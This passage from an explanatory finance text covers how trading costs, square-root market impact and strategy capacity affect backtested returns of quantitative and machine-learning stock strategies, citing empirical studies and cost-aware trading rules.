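For the corrected example, each basis point of trading costs lowers the Sharpe ratio by about 0.083. The ratio reaches zero at 9.6 bp, but the result stops being statistically significant at 3.7 bp, because a t-statistic of 1.96 over 16 years requires a Sharpe ratio of 0.49. An investor who pays 2 bp keeps 6.3% a year. The return on Liu and Zheng's long-short portfolio was also no longer significant at 15 bp, although its break-even cost was 18.9 bp.

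Trading costs reduce net return more for strategies with higher turnover, so the ranking at zero cost may not hold at a realistic cost. If strategy A earns a gross return of 10% with turnover of 100 and strategy B earns 7% with turnover of 40, B has the higher net return at any cost above 3%/60, or 5 bp, per unit of turnover.

The graph should also show a passive investment if investors could have held one instead of using the strategy. Zhou and colleagues include the Nasdaq index, which returned 11.3% over their stock test. Based on their published returns and turnover, the boosted-tree model falls behind the index when transaction costs reach about 8 bp, well below its break-even cost of 13–14 bp. TradingMoE falls behind at about 21 bp.

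## Market impact, capacity and trading rules that account for costs

Assuming a fixed cost per dollar traded is reasonable for a small investor, who can usually buy everything at the quoted price, but a fund often can't. In the most liquid Tokyo stocks, the shares available at the best price at any moment amount to about 0.01% of a day's trading, according to Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) in *The “double” square-root law*. An order for 1% of daily volume is about 100 times the amount available at that price.

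Traders split a large order into many small ones and wait between them. But each purchase uses up some of the shares on offer, and the firms that quote prices tend to raise them afterward. This price movement against the trader is called market impact. It makes the last dollar of a large order more expensive to trade than the first, so doubling the size of a fund more than doubles its trading costs.

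### The square-root law

The usual estimate of impact is the square-root law:

price movement ≈ Y·σ·√(Q/V).

Here σ is the stock's daily volatility, Q is the size of the whole order, V is the stock's daily trading volume and Y is a constant near 1. With σ = 2% and Y = 1, an order for 0.25% of daily volume moves the price by 10 bp, and an order for 1% moves it by 20 bp.

The trader doesn't pay the full 20 bp on every share, because the first shares trade before the price has moved. If the trader buys at a steady rate and the price follows the same square-root path, the average extra cost is two-thirds of the final movement, or about 13 bp. Charging the full 20 bp on the whole order is simpler and more cautious.

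On that cautious basis, market impact alone, before any spread or fees, reaches the original backtest's break-even cost of 14.4 bp when orders are about 0.5% of daily volume. It reaches the corrected strategy's break-even cost of 9.6 bp at 0.23%, or at about 0.5% if the researcher charges only the average impact. These are ordinary order sizes for a fund. Maitrier and colleagues found that large orders in Tokyo were most often between 0.1% and 1% of daily volume.

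### Evidence from complete exchange records

Most early tests used one firm's trades, and they disagreed somewhat about the exponent. Almgren, Thum and colleagues (2005), in *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact*, studied US orders handled by Citigroup and rejected the square root in favour of a 3/5 power. The difference matters most when a researcher extrapolates. Increasing an order from 1% to 10% of daily volume multiplies the impact by 3.2 under a square root and by 4.0 under a 3/5 power.

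The Tokyo Stock Exchange gave researchers much better data, with records that identify the account behind every order. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) used these records for all liquid stocks from 2012 to 2019. They treated an account's consecutive purchases of a stock on the same day as one large order, did the same for sales, and kept only orders that took more than a minute. They estimated the exponent separately for 2,299 samples, one for each stock, or two if the stock traded both before and after a change of trading system in 2015.

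The exponents averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. When Sato and Kanazawa simulated prices with a true exponent of 0.5, the same method gave an average of 0.489 and a standard deviation of 0.062. Estimation error could therefore explain the small shortfall from 0.5 and nearly all the variation between stocks.

The constant averaged 0.84, but Sato and Kanazawa measured volatility as the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices. In a random walk, that gap averages about 1.6 standard deviations, so their result corresponds to a Y of roughly 1.3 in the formula above.

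Evidence from the US is less complete. Goyal, Jegadeesh and Wu (2025), in *Price Impact in Closing Auctions, Opening Auctions, and Continuous Markets*, found that a square-root model fitted US data from 2012 to 2021 significantly better than a linear one. They estimated that an order for 1% of daily volume moves the price by 17.7 bp in the closing auction. An earlier linear model gave only 2.35 bp, so a backtest using it would have left out most of the cost.

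Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, tested the law on Apple shares and estimated an exponent of 0.50, with a 95% interval of 0.32 to 0.66. The data did not identify traders, so Vasaikar inferred large orders from periods when buying or selling dominated. Because such a period can combine several investors' trades, Vasaikar reports two values for the law's constant, 0.69 as measured and 0.34 after a correction taken from another study. The results favor a curved relationship between order size and impact over a linear one, but one stock and 1,012 inferred orders are too little data to determine the exact exponent.

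### Does the order cause the price movement?

In *What the Tokyo data cornucopia reveals about market impact*, Bouchaud describes how the same pattern could appear even if orders had no effect on prices. Suppose a trader correctly predicts that a stock will rise and buys at a steady rate until the rise is over. Typical price movements grow with the square root of time, and the amount bought grows in proportion to time, so the rise is proportional to the square root of the amount bought. The price would have risen anyway, so a backtest shouldn't count the rise as a trading cost.

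The Tokyo records make this explanation unlikely. Sato and Kanazawa estimated the exponent for 1,293 active traders and got an average of 0.493, although those traders presumably differed a lot in how much they knew. Maitrier and colleagues shuffled the traders' identities at random, and the resulting artificial orders, which nobody had decided to place, followed the same law as the real ones. The market seems to react to the buying itself, regardless of what the buyer knows.

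Researchers still don't agree on why the exponent is one half. One theory holds that rising prices draw in more and more waiting sellers, but it predicts that the square root begins at order sizes hundreds of times larger than where it actually appears. Another, proposed by Bonart, derives the law from the fact that price changes are nearly unpredictable. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) objects that this argument determines the variance of the impact, not its average. *Impact is not just volatility* (2019) had already made a similar distinction between average impact and the typical size of price movements.

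Without a theory behind it, the formula is risky to use outside the range where researchers have tested it, which Bouchaud and colleagues give as orders of up to about 10% of daily volume. They also say that impact hardly depends on how fast the trader works, so buying 1% of daily volume over a whole day costs about as much as buying it in an hour. *Market Impact* (2018) calls this controversial. If it is right, a fund can reduce impact by trading less, but trading the same amount more slowly within the day barely helps.

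### How much money the example strategy can manage

Capacity is the amount of capital a strategy can manage before costs use up its return. To estimate it for the corrected example, suppose each leg holds 50 stocks in equal amounts, a typical stock trades $400 million a day, and spreads and fees cost 2 bp per dollar traded. Each position is 2% of capital, so a fund with $50 million places orders of $1 million, or 0.25% of daily volume.

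The calculation for that fund runs as follows:

1. The final price movement is 10 bp, so the average impact is 6.7 bp.
2. Adding 2 bp for spreads and fees gives 8.7 bp per dollar traded.
3. Annual turnover is 83.2 times capital, so trading costs 7.2% a year.
4. The gross return is 8%, which leaves 0.8%.

More generally, the net return on capital K is a − b√K, where a is the return after spreads and fees (6.3% here) and b measures the cost of impact. The net return reaches zero at K = (a/b)², which is about $65 million.

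The fund should stop growing long before it reaches its break-even capital. Its dollar profit, K·(a − b√K), is highest at 4/9 of that amount, or $29 million. At that size, market impact reduces the return by two-thirds of a, to 2.1%. The fund then earns about $610,000 a year, barely enough to pay the people running it.

Capacity estimates are also very sensitive to their assumptions, because both a and b are squared. Halving a cuts capacity by three-quarters, and halving the impact constant quadruples it. Switching between Vasaikar's two constants would change the estimate fourfold.

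Trading costs also rise when other investors follow the same signal. If ten equally large funds trade on it at the same time, their combined order is ten times as large as one fund's and, under the square-root law, moves the price about 3.2 times as far. *Is Trend Still Your Friend?* (2026) applied this law to trend-following funds as if they were one trader. The estimated cost was too small to explain the collapse in their profits, so a crowded strategy can also fail for reasons other than impact.

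### The dispute over real trading costs

Researchers disagree by a factor of ten or more about what it costs to trade well-known patterns in stock returns. The most optimistic figures come from the records of a single manager. Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz (2012), in *Trading Costs of Asset Pricing Anomalies*, a preliminary version of their study, used nearly $1 trillion of trades from 1998 to 2011 and found costs about a tenth as large as earlier estimates. They calculated that US strategies would break even at these fund sizes:

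- $103 billion for size, which buys small companies and shorts large ones;
- $83 billion for value, which buys companies that are cheap relative to their accounts;
- $52 billion for momentum;
- $9 billion for short-term reversal, which buys the past month's losers and has by far the highest turnover.

Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz (2018), in *Trading Costs*, extended the data to $1.7 trillion of trades in 21 countries and again found costs far below those in earlier studies. The manager was AQR, the authors' own firm, according to Institutional Investor's *AQR Investor Worries Over Trading Costs May Be Overblown*.

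Estimating costs from one skilled manager's trades can mislead, because the manager may avoid trades that look expensive, which would make trading seem cheaper than it is. Frazzini and colleagues answer that AQR's models chose trades without regard to cost, and that the first purchases for new clients, which had to follow an index, cost the same as other trades. This is a good answer for AQR, but it doesn't show that another manager would pay as little. The trades were also mostly in large companies. Goyal, Jegadeesh and Wu note that AQR's data covered only 21% of US stocks, which made up 72% of the market's value.

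In *A Taxonomy of Anomalies and Their Trading Costs* (2016), Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov instead estimated each stock's spread from its past prices and charged it to many published strategies. Most strategies that replaced less than half of each leg a month remained profitable, at least when designed to limit trading, but few faster ones did. They estimated capacity at $170 billion for size, $50 billion for value and only $5 billion for momentum. The two studies therefore disagree most about momentum, which requires much more trading than size or value.

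Patton and Weller (2020), in *What you see is not what you get*, inferred costs from the returns that funds earned. They estimated how much stock portfolios earned for each unit of exposure to a factor such as momentum, did the same for mutual funds before fees, and treated the difference as the cost of putting the strategy into practice. In their 2018 draft, which covers 4,267 US funds from 1970 to 2016, this cost was 7.2–7.6% a year for momentum, 2.6–4.1% for value and about zero for size.

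Those figures include much more than trading costs. About half of the momentum figure came from mutual funds generally being unable to sell short, a limit that wouldn't affect the example strategy. About half of the average shortfall on value and momentum was also associated with funds' holdings differing from the standard factor portfolios. Still, Patton and Weller consider their estimates a lower bound for the typical fund, because funds that can trade a factor cheaply probably hold more of it.

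Chen and Velikov (2023), in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, adjusted the returns of 204 anomalies for both bid-ask spreads and the decline in returns after publication. The average strategy then returned only 4 bp a month, or about 0.5% a year. The strongest returned at most 10 bp a month after a correction for data mining. Combining many anomalies raised the net return to about 20 bp a month, before market impact.

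| Study | Source of the cost estimate | Main reason the result may not apply to another investor |
|---|---|---|
| Frazzini and colleagues | One large manager's trades | Other managers may trade less cheaply |
| Novy-Marx and Velikov | Estimated spreads | Leaves out the impact of large orders |
| Patton and Weller | Mutual fund returns | Includes limits on short selling and differences in holdings |
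| Chen and Velikov | Spreads, with lower returns after publication | Leaves out impact, and much of the decline is in gross returns |

The sample period explains part of the gap. Spreads and impact have fallen, so an average that starts in 1970 overstates what a trade costs now. But gross returns have fallen too, and Frazzini and colleagues measured US strategy returns with data going back to 1926. If the return left after spreads is now half its historical average, the square-root law implies that capacity is a quarter of what the historical average suggests.

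The studies' estimates are closer for slow strategies. Goyal, Jegadeesh and Wu estimated that long-short portfolios based on financial ratios such as profitability, rebalanced once a year, cost 17 to 41 bp a year to trade. With the smallest companies excluded, trading in closing auctions cost 9 to 21 bp. For a weekly strategy like the example, a difference of a few basis points per trade between estimates determines whether the investor makes any money.

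### Machine-learning profits in hard-to-trade stocks

Machine-learning strategies usually trade frequently. In *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* (2023), Doron Avramov, Si Cheng and Lior Metzker examined the source of the large profits reported in earlier deep-learning studies. Profits fell considerably whether they excluded very small companies, companies in financial distress or periods of high market volatility. Reasonable trading costs reduced profits further, because the strategies had high turnover and some took extreme positions.

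They found that the models still identified mispriced stocks and remained profitable in recent years and on long positions alone. But the models had learned to predict returns where returns were most predictable, which was often where trading was hardest.

Better forecasting models have not removed this problem. In the November 2026 version of their study, Rahimikia and colleagues pretrained a time-series model on global returns and company characteristics. Given 512 days of past returns, the model had a Sharpe ratio of 7.62, compared with 6.39 for boosted trees. But both ratios are before costs and, as described earlier, the boosted trees earned almost nothing in the largest stocks.

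### Putting costs into the trading rule

These tests subtract costs from a strategy designed without them. This can make a useful forecast look worthless, because a trader who knew the costs would have traded differently.

The simplest change is a no-trade band. The example strategy buys the 50 highest-ranked stocks and sells a stock as soon as it falls to 51st, even though the forecasts for 50th and 51st place are almost the same. With a band, the strategy might still buy only from the top 50 but keep each stock until it falls below 120th. Novy-Marx and Velikov found this the most effective of the simple remedies they tried.

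Suppose the band cuts weekly replacement from 40% to 10% of each leg and the gross return from 8% to 6%, because some holdings now have less favourable forecasts. Annual turnover falls from 83.2 to 20.8 times capital. With the same assumptions about volume, spreads and impact as before, the two versions compare as follows:

| Capital | Order as a share of daily volume | Cost per dollar traded | Net return without band | Net return with band |
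|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.05% | 5.0 bp | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| $50 million | 0.25% | 8.7 bp | 0.8% | 4.2% |
| $200 million | 1% | 15.3 bp | −4.8% | 2.8% |
| $800 million | 4% | 28.7 bp | −15.9% | 0.0% |

The version without the band has the higher gross return but the lower net return at every size in the table. It does better only for an investor too small to move prices, who would pay 2 bp and earn 6.3% instead of 5.6%. The band raises break-even capital from $65 million to about $810 million because it cuts trading by three quarters while preserving most of the return.

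A researcher can also make the forecasts themselves change more slowly, for example by averaging each stock's last four weekly forecasts or by training on returns over 60 days instead of 20. Slower forecasts take longer to reflect news, so this works best when the information behind them stays useful for months.

Nicolae Gârleanu and Lasse Pedersen worked out in 2013 how a trader should combine fast and slow signals when costs rise with the size of the trade. The best rule is to move only part of the way towards a desired portfolio each period:

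new position = old position + τ × (aim − old position),

where τ is between 0 and 1, and is smaller when trading is expensive. The aim is not the portfolio that would be best today without costs. It is an average of today's best portfolio and those the trader expects to want later, because a position bought now will still be there next week.

This gives more weight to signals that last. In the simplest version of the model, a signal that loses a fraction φ of its strength each period keeps a share τ/(τ + φ(1 − τ)) of the weight it would have without costs. When the trader closes a fifth of the gap each week (τ = 0.2), a signal that fades by 5% a week keeps 83% of its weight and one that fades by 50% keeps 33%, even if both predict the same return for the coming week.

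Gârleanu and Pedersen assumed that impact grows in proportion to the trade, which makes the mathematics manageable. The square-root law changes how a trader should respond to weak signals. Noguer i Alonso puts costs inside the choice of position q. In simplified form, the trader maximises

q·m − C(q) − γσ²q²/2,

where m is the forecast return, C(q) is the trading cost, γ is aversion to risk and σ is volatility. Ignoring the risk term, proportional impact makes C(q) grow with q², and the best trade is then proportional to m. Under the square-root law, C(q) grows with q to the power 1.5, and the best trade is proportional to m². A forecast half as strong justifies a trade only a quarter as large. Bouchaud warns that traders who assume proportional impact will therefore trade too much on weak signals and lose money after costs.

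Designing portfolios to reduce trading costs helps slow-trading strategies most. When Frazzini and colleagues adjusted their global portfolios this way, while keeping them close to the originals, break-even size rose from $190 billion to $811 billion for value but only from $13 billion to $17 billion for short-term reversal. For the size strategy, it rose from $156 billion to $1.8 trillion. The $1.8 trillion estimate depends heavily on extrapolation because it is about twice the value of all the trades in their data.

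All these methods start from a forecasting model that was trained without costs. *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier*, by Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Lasse Pedersen, instead trains a model to choose portfolio weights directly, with an objective that rewards return and penalises both risk and the cost of moving from the previous portfolio. An objective based only on forecast error rewards predicting a tiny company's next month as much as a large company's next year. Including costs favours signals that last and stocks that trade heavily. The paper reports better returns after costs than the usual two-step approach, in which a model forecasts returns and a separate rule turns the forecasts into trades.

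The best portfolio depends on the investor's wealth, because larger investors move prices more. Researchers should therefore report the assumed capital with any net return. The trading rule may use volume and volatility figures only from before each trade, but the backtest should base costs on the actual figures for the day of the trade.

The band width, trading speed and cost penalty are also settings, so the researcher should choose them by net return in the validation windows. Even if the example's band was chosen this way, its net return of 4.2% on $50 million gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 and a t-statistic of 1.7 over 16 years, which is not statistically significant.
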